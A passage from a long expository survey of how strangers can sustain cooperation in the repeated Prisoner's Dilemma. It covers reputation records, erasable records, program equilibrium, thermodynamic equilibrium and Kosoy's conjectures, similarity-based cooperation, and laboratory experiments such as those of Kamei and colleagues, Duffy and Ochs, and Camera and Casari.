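When g is below 1, the strategy is grim trigger with the rounds divided into N separate games, as in Ellison's version of contagion. A single entry makes a player's record bad, but only in the game where it occurred. Let D be the average number of further rounds the player lives to play in that game. A bad record lowers the player's future payoff by about D, so D must be above g to deter cheating and below l to make punishment worthwhile. Each partner in those rounds must also defect and so gets a bad record too. One mistake therefore leads directly to about D more bad records, and D must be below 1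 for them to die out. D can be both above g and below 1 only if g is below 1.

In B, D must be between 0.5 and 1. If players live for 1,000 rounds on average, this requires roughly 700 to 1,100 separate games, and a player plays each one fewer than two times on average. People seem unlikely to organise their dealings this way, so GrimK's 67% is probably a better guide to what simple records can achieve in B.

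When g is 1 or more, some players must be what Clark and colleagues call supercooperators, whose records tell them to cooperate with everyone, including partners who will defect. Within each separate game, a player goes through four stages:

1. At first, defect on everyone.
2. After J entries, cooperate only with partners who will cooperate.
3. After K more entries, cooperate with everyone.
4. After one more entry, defect on everyone for life.

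In the third stage, players are so close to losing their good standing that they will accept the loss l to protect it. Under GrimK this temptation limited the cooperative share, but here it helps because supercooperators get new entries only by mistake. Fewer players therefore reach the last stage, and the other players have fewer defectors to punish.

The share of supercooperators must stay below 1/(1+g), though. A permanent defector earns 1+g from each of them, so defecting for life would otherwise earn at least as much as full cooperation. Newborns and other players with good prospects must also have enough to lose by cheating. Together, these conditions require l to be greater than g + g², which is 2 when g = 1.

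### Records that show what the partner did

Cooperation becomes possible in all three examples if a player's record also includes the partner's move in each match. Clark and colleagues call such records second-order. With these records, mutual defection no longer has to count against either player. Alice can keep her good standing when she and a partner in bad standing both defect, but she loses it if she defects on a partner who cooperates.

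Bad standing need not be permanent either, since a player can return to good standing after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. In A, two such rounds are enough, because the player loses about 2 in them and gains only 1 by cheating. If 1% of matches between cooperators wrongly put a given player in bad standing, about 2% of players are in bad standing at any time. Clark and colleagues prove that when lives are long and mistakes are rare, strict, coordination-proof equilibria can bring the cooperative share close to 100% in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

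In Heller and Mohlin's model, players saw samples of both sides' past moves. They could cooperate only in mild games, because their punishments often looked like cheating. With lifelong records, both partners can see if either is in bad standing, and if so, both defect.

Another solution is to let either partner exit, which gives both less than mutual cooperation would. Players never gain by leaving a cooperative partner, so records don't need to distinguish justified exits from unjustified ones. Players can then punish anyone who has cheated by refusing to deal with them, and a record of each player's own moves is enough.

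### When honest cooperation often fails

These results assume that mistakes are very rare. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies larger amounts of noise. In its model, a match between two cooperators succeeds with probability s, and any match with a defector fails. Future partners see only a player's successes and failures, so they can't tell whether a match failed because of bad luck or because someone defected, or which player defected.

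The best coordination-proof equilibrium for long-lived players is a tolerant form of contagion. After a failure, a random draw decides whether the players involved lose their good standing for life. The highest possible share with good standing is

p = (1+g)/2 + √[((1+g)/2)² − g/s],

provided that s is at least 4g/(1+g)². If s is lower, nobody cooperates. The average payoff is p². The loss l doesn't matter, because cooperating with a defector can never produce a success.

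In A and C, g = 1, so any noise at all rules out cooperation. In B, cooperation requires that at least eight out of nine honest attempts succeed. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2023), in an earlier draft, also calculate the best payoff for patient fixed partners under the same noise, which is 1 − g(1−s)/s when this is positive. For B, the two formulas give:

| Chance that cooperation succeeds | Best average payoff among strangers | Best average payoff with a fixed partner |
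|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.91 |

Strangers do worse because players who lose their good standing cause failures for others. As fewer players remain in good standing, that standing is also worth less. Failures must then lead to punishment more often to deter cheating, which reduces the number in good standing further. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities of strangers are best suited to dealings in which the temptation to cheat is small and few honest attempts fail.

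The gap narrows if players can avoid a partner without this counting as a failure. In B with s = 0.90, this raises the best average payoff among strangers from 0.69 to 0.89. The gap also depends on coordination-proofness. Without it, strangers can sometimes do as well as fixed partners, but only if two players in bad standing defect on each other even though both would gain by agreeing to cooperate.

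### Records that players can change

In the models so far, players could influence their records only through their behaviour. Online sellers, however, can sometimes get customers to remove bad reviews. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies a model in which players can erase any entry, good or bad, before the next partner sees it. Players now discount the future both because they may die and because they are impatient even if they survive. Pei proves that if impatience stays fixed and lifespans become very long, players almost always defect in every equilibrium.

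The reason is that a player's prospects can never get worse. Anyone can defect, erase the new entry and show the next partner the same record as before. So players cooperate only if cooperating improves their prospects, and prospects can't keep improving forever.

Suppose players in A value a payoff next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. A player's future payoffs are then worth between 0 and 2/(1−0.9) = 20 in total. Cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by 1, so it must raise the value of their future payoffs by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A player can therefore cooperate at most 18 times on average, however long they live. If the average life is 10,000 rounds, this is less than 0.2% of rounds.

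The argument works only if players are impatient. If they discount the future only because they may die, as in Clark and colleagues' model, the possible value of their future grows with their lifespan, so the argument gives no useful limit.

Letting players add false entries causes a similar problem if records are noisy. A player could show today any record they will be able to show tomorrow, so their prospects can never improve. Only the threat of worse prospects can then make them cooperate. But noise sometimes worsens the prospects of players who do cooperate, and prospects can't keep getting worse forever either.

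With lifespans of intermediate length, some cooperation is possible, but erasing reverses the usual ranking of the games. An earlier version of the paper (Pei 2024) describes an equilibrium for offensive games such as C. Players are junior until they have a recorded act of cooperation, and senior from then on. Juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect on everyone. Each player cooperates once and then benefits from the cooperation of juniors. Juniors are willing to cooperate with seniors because, in C, a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner defects. In A and B, players never cooperate if each player's payoffs also vary slightly in ways that only that player can see.

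When players have very short lives, their records can affect few later interactions. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each agent has one interaction when young and one when old, and only the second partner sees a one-bit record of the first interaction. No later partner can reward or punish what the agent does when old.

Players may also abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. Wolitzky describes a solution that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proposed in 2001, in which newcomers always cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect on them. This penalizes players who start again, but also honest newcomers. If mistakes are possible, being able to change names freely limits what even very patient players can achieve.

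The people who write the records may also have reasons to distort them. Wolitzky reports that when eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often responded to bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers negatively, so only sellers' reputations remained at stake.

### Image scoring and standing

Biologists study the same problem under the name indirect reciprocity, in which people help others partly to earn a good reputation. Image scoring comes from this literature and, unlike GrimK, gives players no strict reason to refuse anyone.

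In the rival approach, called standing, a player can refuse to help someone in bad standing without harming their own reputation. This gives players strict incentives, but Clark and colleagues object that it requires too much information. To judge whether Bob was right to refuse Carol, Alice must know Carol's standing at the time, which depends on how Carol treated somebody else, and so on. Clark and colleagues' second-order records need only one step of this chain, because Carol's own move shows whether she was in good standing when she met Bob.

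Wolitzky notes that biologists tend to compare a few chosen strategies, whereas economists usually let players choose any strategy. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) takes a more general approach, identifying all the norms that are evolutionarily stable when actions or assessments are noisy, as well as norms under which every mutant strategy earns the same payoff.

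Their results are for public assessment, where everyone agrees on each player's reputation, even if it is wrong. Under private assessment, players can disagree about reputations, and a single mistake can lead to many more disagreements. If Alice wrongly thinks Bob is in bad standing and refuses to help him, Carol, who thinks well of Bob, may lower her opinion of Alice. Others may then disagree with Carol about Alice.

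## Seeing a stranger's full history, program or type

A stranger could see a partner's full history, or even the partner's program, rather than a record that summarises past play. Full visibility makes cooperation possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also allows bad outcomes. Kosoy has conjectured that players would do better with a limited view.

### When a history is as good as source code

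In an online discussion, Kosoy argued that seeing a player's entire history is equivalent to seeing their source code. A commenter objected that a history doesn't show what the player will do later, or would do with other partners. Source code has limits too, since some facts about a program's behaviour can't be proved from its text. Kosoy replied that the claim is about a fixed policy, for which a player needs only an opponent's history to simulate the opponent's move in a given round.

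A player's history doesn't show that she has just changed policy. Suppose everyone follows the same policy, and Alice decides to cheat Bob this round. Her history still looks like everyone else's, so Bob simulates the usual policy, expects her to cooperate, and loses l. If he could read her program, he would notice the change before making his move. So when players see only histories, punishment has to come from later partners, whereas visible programs let the current partner punish. In a single-round game, histories are empty and nobody has a reason to cooperate, but readable programs can be enough to support cooperation.

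### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that plays one round for them and can read the other player's program. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects, both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in A, B and C, even if the players are impatient, because deviating is punished in the same round.

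The same method supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could get by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, as long as each gets at least their floor. In A, for example, two matching programs could each cooperate with a probability of 10%. Each player would get 0.1, and neither would gain by submitting a different program, because that would yield at most 0. Alice's program could also always cooperate while Bob's cooperates with a probability of 60%, which gives her 0.2 and him 1.4. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. Full visibility therefore has the same problem as the folk theorem, in that it allows bad equilibria as well as good ones.

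Changing partners every round does not weaken the threat, because the threat requires neither memory nor a second meeting. But the whole population has to use the same text. If a population used ten equally common versions that differed only in their spacing, each version would cooperate with a tenth of the players it met, and the average payoff in A would be 0.1 instead of 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

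Other programs respond to what the partner's program does rather than how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, and that never cooperate with a partner who defects. A simpler program, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld in 2019, simulates the partner's program playing against it and then makes the same move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε each one cooperates without running a simulation. With ε = 0.01 in example A, a partner who always defects gets 0.02 and a partner who always cooperates gets 1.

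Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that shows both players a simulation of their own encounter before they move. With only one level of simulation, players who have watched it know they are in the real encounter, where their moves can no longer influence anyone, so they defect. If the simulated players also watch a simulation first, and this repeats at every level with a 1% chance each time that the device shows nothing and the players must move immediately, players can never tell whether they are real or simulated and being watched by players one level up.

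Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the chance that the device does not refuse corresponds to δ, here 0.99. In A, two strangers who meet only once can therefore sustain cooperation with grim trigger if the device works at least half the time. Strangers gain the same power over each other that fixed partners have, but the game also has the folk theorem's bad equilibria. For instance, one player could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

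All these schemes also require that the program a partner reads is the one that makes the move. Anyone who could display one program and run another would display a cooperative one and defect. A learner would also first have to find out what other players' source code means. Kosoy considers this a major unsolved problem, because the learner must work it out by meeting many different agents, each only once.

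### Thermodynamic equilibrium

If full visibility leaves too many equilibria, one remedy is a stricter definition of equilibrium. *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015), which summarises work with a colleague, Scott, proposes one. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and so should cooperate.

In a thermodynamic equilibrium, players usually choose what pays best but sometimes choose something worse. Each player chooses strategy a with a probability proportional to

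exp(u(a)/T),

where u(a) is the strategy's expected payoff, given how the others choose, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Equivalently, each player maximises their expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their choices, which measures how random those choices are. (Economists use the same formula in what they call a logit equilibrium.) In a single round of example A, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a player cooperates with probability 1/(1+e^(1/T)). This is 27% when T = 1 and about 0.005% when T = 0.1.

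A thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature is a limit of thermodynamic equilibria as the temperature T falls to 0. Every game has at least one. Mistakes disappear in the limit, but their relative frequencies as T falls still matter, because mistakes that lose a lot of payoff become rare much faster than mistakes that lose little. Two strategies that earn the same payoff remain equally likely at every temperature.

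This is still not strict enough for programs that read each other's full text. Kosoy believes that it rules out two programs that always defect, but keeps identical programs that cooperate with each other with any fixed probability above zero, such as 10%. These programs depend on an endless series of threats. Each defects against any program that won't cooperate 10% of the time, any that doesn't make this same threat, any that doesn't threaten those who fail to make it, and so on. If the series had a last threat, nobody would have a reason to make it, so nobody would have a reason to make the one before it either, and so on back to the first.

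Kosoy therefore limits what strategies can react to. At the first level, a strategy reacts only to the partner's move. This amounts to a repeated game in which very patient players respond only to the partner's last move. At the second level, a strategy reacts to the partner's first-level strategy, at the third, to the partner's second-level strategy, and so on.

### Reacting only to the partner's last move

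Kosoy later stated directly that if strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can depend only on the partner's last action, then as the players become very patient, the only thermodynamic equilibrium is mutual cooperation. Kosoy was "rather confident" that a more rigorous version would be a theorem, but did not give a proof.

A smaller version with three strategies shows why it is plausible. A very patient player in example A gets these average payoffs per round:

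| | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium here, since nothing earns more than 0 against it. It is not a thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature, for the following reasons:

1. Tit-for-tat never earns less than unconditional cooperation, so each player chooses it at least as often.
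2. Defectors profit only from unconditional cooperators. If the partner always cooperates with probability c and plays tit-for-tat with probability t, defecting earns 2c and tit-for-tat earns c + t. Since t is at least c, tit-for-tat also earns at least as much as defecting. It therefore has a probability of at least 1/3 at every temperature.
3. Suppose one player kept defecting with some fixed probability as T fell to 0. The other player would then lose a fixed amount by always cooperating instead of playing tit-for-tat, and would stop doing so. That would leave the defector with nobody to exploit, earning almost nothing, while tit-for-tat would earn at least 1/3. So the first player would stop defecting, which contradicts the assumption.

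Only tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation are left at zero temperature, and players who use them always cooperate with each other. The same argument works in B and C, where exploiting a cooperator also earns no more than 2. The formula gives these probabilities for A:

| Temperature | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27% | 38% | 0.52 |
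| 0.1 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 47% | 53% | 1.00 |

In Kosoy's full version, players toss m coins to decide how to respond to each move, so they can cooperate with many different probabilities. Some move must also remain possible whatever the partner does, which keeps play from getting stuck. Kosoy believes that the only equilibrium strategy always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability 2⁻ᵐ after defection. With ten coins, this is tit-for-tat that forgives about one defection in a thousand. That description may be too narrow, because more forgiving strategies earn the same once nobody defects. In the three-strategy version, unconditional cooperation ties with tit-for-tat in this way and keeps nearly half the probability. These ties need not change the outcome, but a proof would have to deal with them.

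An older result points in the same direction. In 1978, Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with the help of Jonathan Cave, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for players who remember only the partner's last move. Each player then has eight strategies, which combine one of two opening moves with one of four ways of responding. They repeatedly removed every strategy that never did better than some other strategy and sometimes did worse. Only tit-for-tat with a cooperative opening was left. Aumann and Sorin (1989) write in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* that this was a pure computation and nobody had a theoretical explanation for it.

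### The finite-state conjecture

Real agents have no obvious reason to forget everything before the last round. Kosoy therefore suggested limiting strategies to a finite number of internal states, and perhaps requiring that every state be reachable from every other. As with the resettable hypotheses in haggling, tit-for-tat meets this requirement and grim trigger doesn't. Kosoy's "bold conjecture" is that in any suitable repeated game with such strategies, all thermodynamic equilibria are Pareto-optimal in the limit of great patience. If this is true, learning agents of an appropriate kind should reach Pareto-optimal outcomes.

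The conjecture marked a change of mind for Kosoy. In 2019, commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy doubted that one should expect every group of good agents to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. An ordinary Nash equilibrium seemed to Kosoy a more reasonable goal, though Pareto-optimal outcomes might be the most likely to emerge because learners could reach them from more starting points. Abram Demski, who also researches agents, replied that one could at least ask an algorithm to reach such outcomes with other agents that use the same algorithm. Kosoy agreed that this was worth studying, but asked how similar two algorithms would have to be and what the agents would have to give up in other situations.

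Kosoy then extended the idea to populations. There are several ways to limit what players know about each new partner:

- They see a fixed, finite part of the partner's history.
- They submit a small automaton, a device with a few internal states, which reads the partner's full history and reports only its final state.
- They use such an automaton to read the partner's source code.
- They see everything but can't remember much of it.

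In the last case, a learner's memory has to grow with its patience, because a fixed amount can't store probabilities precisely enough. Kosoy suggests that a multiple of log(1/(1−γ)) may be enough, which is roughly what a player needs to count events over a lifetime. Counting to a thousand takes about 10 bits, and to a million about 20.

None of this has been proved. The conjecture doesn't define which games are suitable, and Kosoy wasn't sure whether players must be able to return to every state. For populations, Kosoy said only that a limited view "should" lead to superrationality.

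Another reason to doubt that the argument carries over to strangers is that it relies on tit-for-tat never earning less than unconditional cooperation. This is false if partners change and see only each other's last move, because a player who punishes a defector looks like a defector to the next partner, as with image scoring. In A, a patient Alice does better by always cooperating if more than half of the players she might meet play tit-for-tat. Heller and Mohlin's result for offensive games adds to the doubt, since cooperation failed there no matter how many of a partner's own moves players saw. A theorem for populations would probably have to specify which part of the history players see, as well as how much.

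*Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) provides some support for the general idea when partners are fixed. In its model, players get imperfect signals of each other's moves, and fewer outcomes are possible in equilibrium if their strategies have finitely many states. With only two states, essentially the only cooperative equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which players repeat a move that went well and otherwise switch. But ruling out some equilibria is a much weaker result than ruling out all but the Pareto-optimal ones.

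### A theorem for players with common interests

Aumann and Sorin proved that short memories can lead to cooperation, but only in games with common interests, where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. In their simplest example, two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the second option forever, even though both would prefer the first.

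The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Two fixed partners play for a very long time, or are very patient.
- Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton with a fixed strategy.
- Such an automaton remembers at most a fixed number of the other player's latest moves.
- Every automaton that always makes the same move has a positive probability.
- The players don't randomise.

Equilibria then exist, and in all of them, both players get close to the best payoff.

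To see why, suppose the players were stuck on the second option. Alice could start choosing the first option every time. Bob would conclude that she was an automaton and experiment to find out which one. He would eventually learn that she always chose the first option, and he would then choose it too, because that is his best reply. Alice would gain by switching, so the players couldn't have been in equilibrium.

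Short memory matters because Bob must be willing to experiment. If some automata punished a single wrong move forever, he might prefer to stay with the second option. Aumann and Sorin show that the theorem fails if such automata are likely enough, even though they need only a few internal states. It also fails if automata remember their own past moves, because they can use those moves to keep a punishment going. Limiting the number of states is therefore not enough for this theorem, which suggests that Kosoy's extra requirement, that players can return to every state, is important.

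The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have common interests, since each player's favourite outcome is to exploit the other. In games without common interests, each player can gain by posing as an automaton that insists on their own favourite outcome, and there may be no equilibrium without randomising. Aumann and Sorin prove that there is no such equilibrium in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They conjecture, "with some trepidation", that the same holds whenever no outcome is best, or tied for best, for both players, which would include the Prisoner's Dilemma.

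The proof also requires Alice to keep the same partner. If she met someone new each round, no partner could learn from her choices unless her past moves were visible.

### Cooperating with similar partners

Players might see only how similar they are to their partner, rather than a history or a program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) analyses players who submit policies whose only input is a single number, the difference between the two policies. In the simplest case, a policy is a threshold θ, and the player cooperates if the observed difference is at most θ and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

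If Alice submits a threshold of 0.5 and Bob submits 0.75, their thresholds differ by 0.25. Alice's policy cooperates if her noise is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time. Bob's policy cooperates if his noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. If both submit 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate.

If Alice lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so she cooperates only if her noise is at most 0.8, while Bob cooperates only if his is at most 0.9. Her cooperation falls by 20 percentage points and his by 10. In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, which converts to g = l = 0.5, her payoff falls from 1 to 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.95. Defecting more raises her payoff, but she also looks different to Bob, so he cooperates less, and this lowers her payoff by more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

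The same calculation gives quite different results for A, B and C:

| Example | Alice's payoff if she lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9 | Positive thresholds that both can submit in equilibrium | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Any up to 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.83 | 5/6 to 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.04 | Up to 2/3 | 0.78 |

Alice is indifferent in A, which matches Oesterheld and colleagues' finding that the equilibrium is not strict there. In C, exploiting a cooperator is so profitable that lowering the threshold raises a player's payoff, so full cooperation fails. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if g is at most (l+1)/2, the same boundary that separates mild from acute games in Heller and Mohlin's model. Permanent defection is an equilibrium in all three.

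These results depend on the type of noise. Making the noise ten times larger changes nothing essential, since the players can also make their thresholds ten times larger. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is never an equilibrium of this threshold game, because even identical policies sometimes look too different for the players to cooperate.

The measure of difference matters too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome in which both players get more than their floor, some measure makes it an equilibrium, so a badly chosen measure could support very unfair outcomes. They also show how to avoid this in symmetric games where the effects of the two players' moves add up, as in A. If the measure treats both players alike, makes copies look most similar, and reveals little about policies that are very different, the best equilibrium gives both players the same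 payoff, because a player who was getting less could copy the other's policy.

Finding these equilibria is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, with the two networks taking turns adapting to each other. None of the 26 pairs with random starting points learned to cooperate. When they first trained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and full cooperation.

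The threshold policies would also work with a new partner every round, as long as each pair observed its own difference. If everyone had a threshold of 1, a player who lowered theirs would do worse in every match. Small differences do less harm than they do with Tennenholtz's program, since players with thresholds of 1 and 0.9 still cooperate most of the time. But players must commit to a policy before they see the difference, because anyone who could see it first and then choose freely would defect.

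### Recognising types in a population

Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, study randomly matched players who follow rules of thumb that are not worth changing for a single match. A partner may recognise a player's rule from earlier dealings or from involuntary signs, such as blushing when lying. In each period, one player reconsiders and usually adopts the most successful rule in use. Occasionally the player copies someone at random, and very rarely tries a rule that nobody is using.

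If players can always tell whether a partner follows the same rule as they do, the population cooperates in the long run. The successful rule, much like Tennenholtz's program, is to cooperate with players who follow it and defect against everyone else. Universal defection doesn't last, because even a few players with this rule can recognise each other and cooperate, and they lose nothing to the defectors. So unlike program equilibrium, this model predicts which equilibrium a population will reach.

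With imperfect recognition, the new rule needs a head start. Suppose players in A correctly recognise whether a partner follows their rule with probability r, and cooperate if the partner seems to. Among permanent defectors, they sometimes cooperate by mistake, so they earn more than the defectors only if their share of the population is above (1−r)/(2r−1):

| Correct recognition | Share needed to do better than defectors | Average payoff once everyone follows the rule |
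|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.75 |

In the long run, the rule that does better when the two are equally common wins. Levine and Pesendorfer's theorem therefore implies cooperation in A if recognition is more than 75% accurate, and defection if it is less. Even above 75%, when everyone has come to follow the same rule, players still punish partners who mistakenly appear to be different. If players can also harm each other in a way that harms themselves, the long-run outcome can be worse than if nobody could recognise anyone.

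Mimics are a more serious threat. Levine and Pesendorfer add a rule whose followers look to every partner like followers of the partner's own rule, though they can't recognise anyone themselves. Cooperation then disappears in the long run, even if everyone else can identify each other perfectly.

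## Laboratory experiments with people who see strangers' records

Economists have tested some of these theories on students who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. A computer forms new pairs every round, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. When a game ends, another begins, so the students can learn from experience.

Cooperation among people who knew nothing about their partners ranged from 7.5% of choices in one experiment to almost 60% in another. Information about partners raised cooperation a lot in one experiment and a little in a second, but had no measurable effect in a third.

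### A test built on Takahashi's condition

Kamei and colleagues designed their experiment to meet Takahashi's condition for cooperation among players who see their partners' past moves. 192 students at Osaka University took part online in early 2021. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 15. If only one defected, the defector got 35 and the cooperator 5. Subtracting 15 from each payoff and dividing by 15 gives g=1/3 and l=2/3, so the game is defensive, like B, but with a smaller temptation and a smaller loss.

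The students played in groups of four. The continuation probability was 14/15, so a game lasted 15 rounds on average. Nobody could tell whether they had met a partner before. Each student took part in one of three treatments:

- In the baseline, they saw only the results of their own matches.
- In the second treatment, they also saw their current partner's moves in the last five rounds.
- In the third, they saw those moves and the moves of the partner's opponents.

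Cooperation can be an equilibrium in all three. With these payoffs and four players, contagion works if δ is at least 0.44, and Takahashi's condition requires 0.625. The theory therefore implies that records can support cooperation here, but not that they will increase it.

| | No records | Partner's moves | Both sides' moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 68.6% | 72.9% | 63.6% |
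| Cooperation in all rounds | 52.1% | 50.7% | 58.5% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 21.9% | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Share who copy their last partner's move | 61.3% | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Share who respond to the partner's record | – | 35.7% | 58.2% |
| Share with other strategies | 16.8% | 19.2% | 8.1% |

Kamei and colleagues estimated the shares by listing strategies and finding the mix that best explained everyone's choices, allowing for mistakes.

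The differences in cooperation are not statistically significant. People cooperated much more often with partners whose records showed cooperation, but they seem to have done this instead of copying their last partner, and total cooperation hardly changed.

Kamei and colleagues attribute this mainly to people who always defect. If 21.9% of people do so, a random group of four includes at least one of them 63% of the time. Suppose a permanent defector plays with three people who copy their last partner's move. Whoever meets the defector will defect in the next round, while the other two swap moves, so once cooperation falls, it never recovers. On average, all three are ready to defect after five or six rounds. This fits the experiment, where cooperation declined during a game.

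But records should help in such a group. Suppose the three cooperate with anyone who has cooperated in at least a fifth of the visible rounds, a rule that about 12% of the people in the second treatment seem to have followed. They would then defect against the permanent defector and almost always cooperate with each other, so about half of all choices would be cooperative. Permanent defectors are therefore a better explanation for incomplete cooperation than for the failure of records to raise it. Records may have failed partly because many people still copied their last partner's choice, and so defected against people who had done nothing wrong.

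People were also far more forgiving than the players in Heller and Mohlin's cooperative equilibrium for defensive games, who defect on anyone with two or more visible defections. With five visible moves, those players would accept at most one defection. The estimated share of people this strict was about 5% in the second treatment and 3% in the third. The comparison is inexact because Heller and Mohlin's players belong to an infinite population and see random samples. Kamei and colleagues' list of strategies also left out the rule behind Takahashi's condition, which is to cooperate only if neither player has ever defected.

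The experiment is too small to establish that records have no effect. Each treatment had four sessions, and when students could see their partner's moves, cooperation ranged from 34% in one session to 73% in another. After adjusting for differences between the students, Kamei and colleagues estimate that seeing the partner's moves raised cooperation by about 5 percentage points. The standard error is 9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 22. They estimate that seeing both sides' moves raised cooperation by 12 points, with a range from −6 to 31.

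Their conclusion that information alone may not raise cooperation also rests on a criticism of earlier experiments. Those experiments found that records help, but they changed something else at the same time. In a 2013 experiment by Stahl, players carried labels like Kandori's, which didn't count defections against partners with bad labels, so players had less to judge for themselves. In some other experiments, people chose whether to report what their partners had done, so the amount of information depended on their own behaviour. In others, the records showed who the partner was.

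### Fixed and changing partners

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared fixed and changing partners directly, with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The payoffs were 20 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, 30 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. This gives g=1 and l=1, so the game is example A, on the border between offensive and defensive. The continuation probability was 0.90. The results for groups of 14 were:

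| Partners | Information about the partner | All rounds | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everything in their shared game | 54.9% | 46.2% | 63.4% |
| Changing | None | 7.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Changing | Average payoff in the partner's last match | 17.6% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Changing | The partner's last move | 17.3% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

In the first round, people with fixed partners cooperated 48% of the time and people with changing partners and no information 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates then diverged as players gained experience. In four other sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the type of matching partway through. Cooperation collapsed as soon as fixed partners became changing ones and rose sharply when the switch went the other way, so people were responding to the matching rather than following a habit.

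In theory, players with changing partners could have cooperated much more than they did. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion is an equilibrium in this game for groups of up to 30. Takahashi's equilibrium is also possible when players see their partner's last move, provided they defect 56% of the time against a partner who has just defected.

Information about partners raised cooperation somewhat, but from a very low base. Seeing the average payoff in a partner's last match raised it by 10 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. That average shows how many of the two players defected, but not which one if only one did. Seeing the partner's last move raised cooperation by about as much, but with only three sessions Duffy and Ochs couldn't rule out chance. In both cases, cooperation stayed far below the level for fixed partners.

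In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 people how many of the other 13 people in their group would have to cooperate in a single round before they would too. Fourteen would never cooperate, and one would cooperate whatever the others did. The 28 who were willing to cooperate required eight others on average. That is about nine willing people per group of 14, so nearly all of them would have to cooperate for a typical one to join in. When the same people then played the repeated game with changing partners, they cooperated only 4% of the time.

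### Substantial cooperation among strangers

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation. In their main experiment, 160 Purdue University students played in groups of four with a continuation probability of 0.95. The payoffs were 25 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, 30 for a lone defector and 5 for a lone cooperator, so g and l are both 1/3. This is another border game, but with a much smaller temptation and loss than A.

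| What people saw or could do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Saw only their own matches | 59.5% |
| Saw everyone's moves, without identities | 58.6% |
| Saw everyone's moves, with ID numbers | 81.5% |
| Saw only their own matches, but could pay to punish their partner | 74.2% |

Even without records, cooperation rose with experience, from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two.

This is also the clearest case of records helping, since histories with ID numbers raised cooperation by 22 percentage points. Camera and Casari conclude that information must be linked to an individual to have an effect. But the students largely ignored what a partner had done to others, and defected on people who had previously defected on them.

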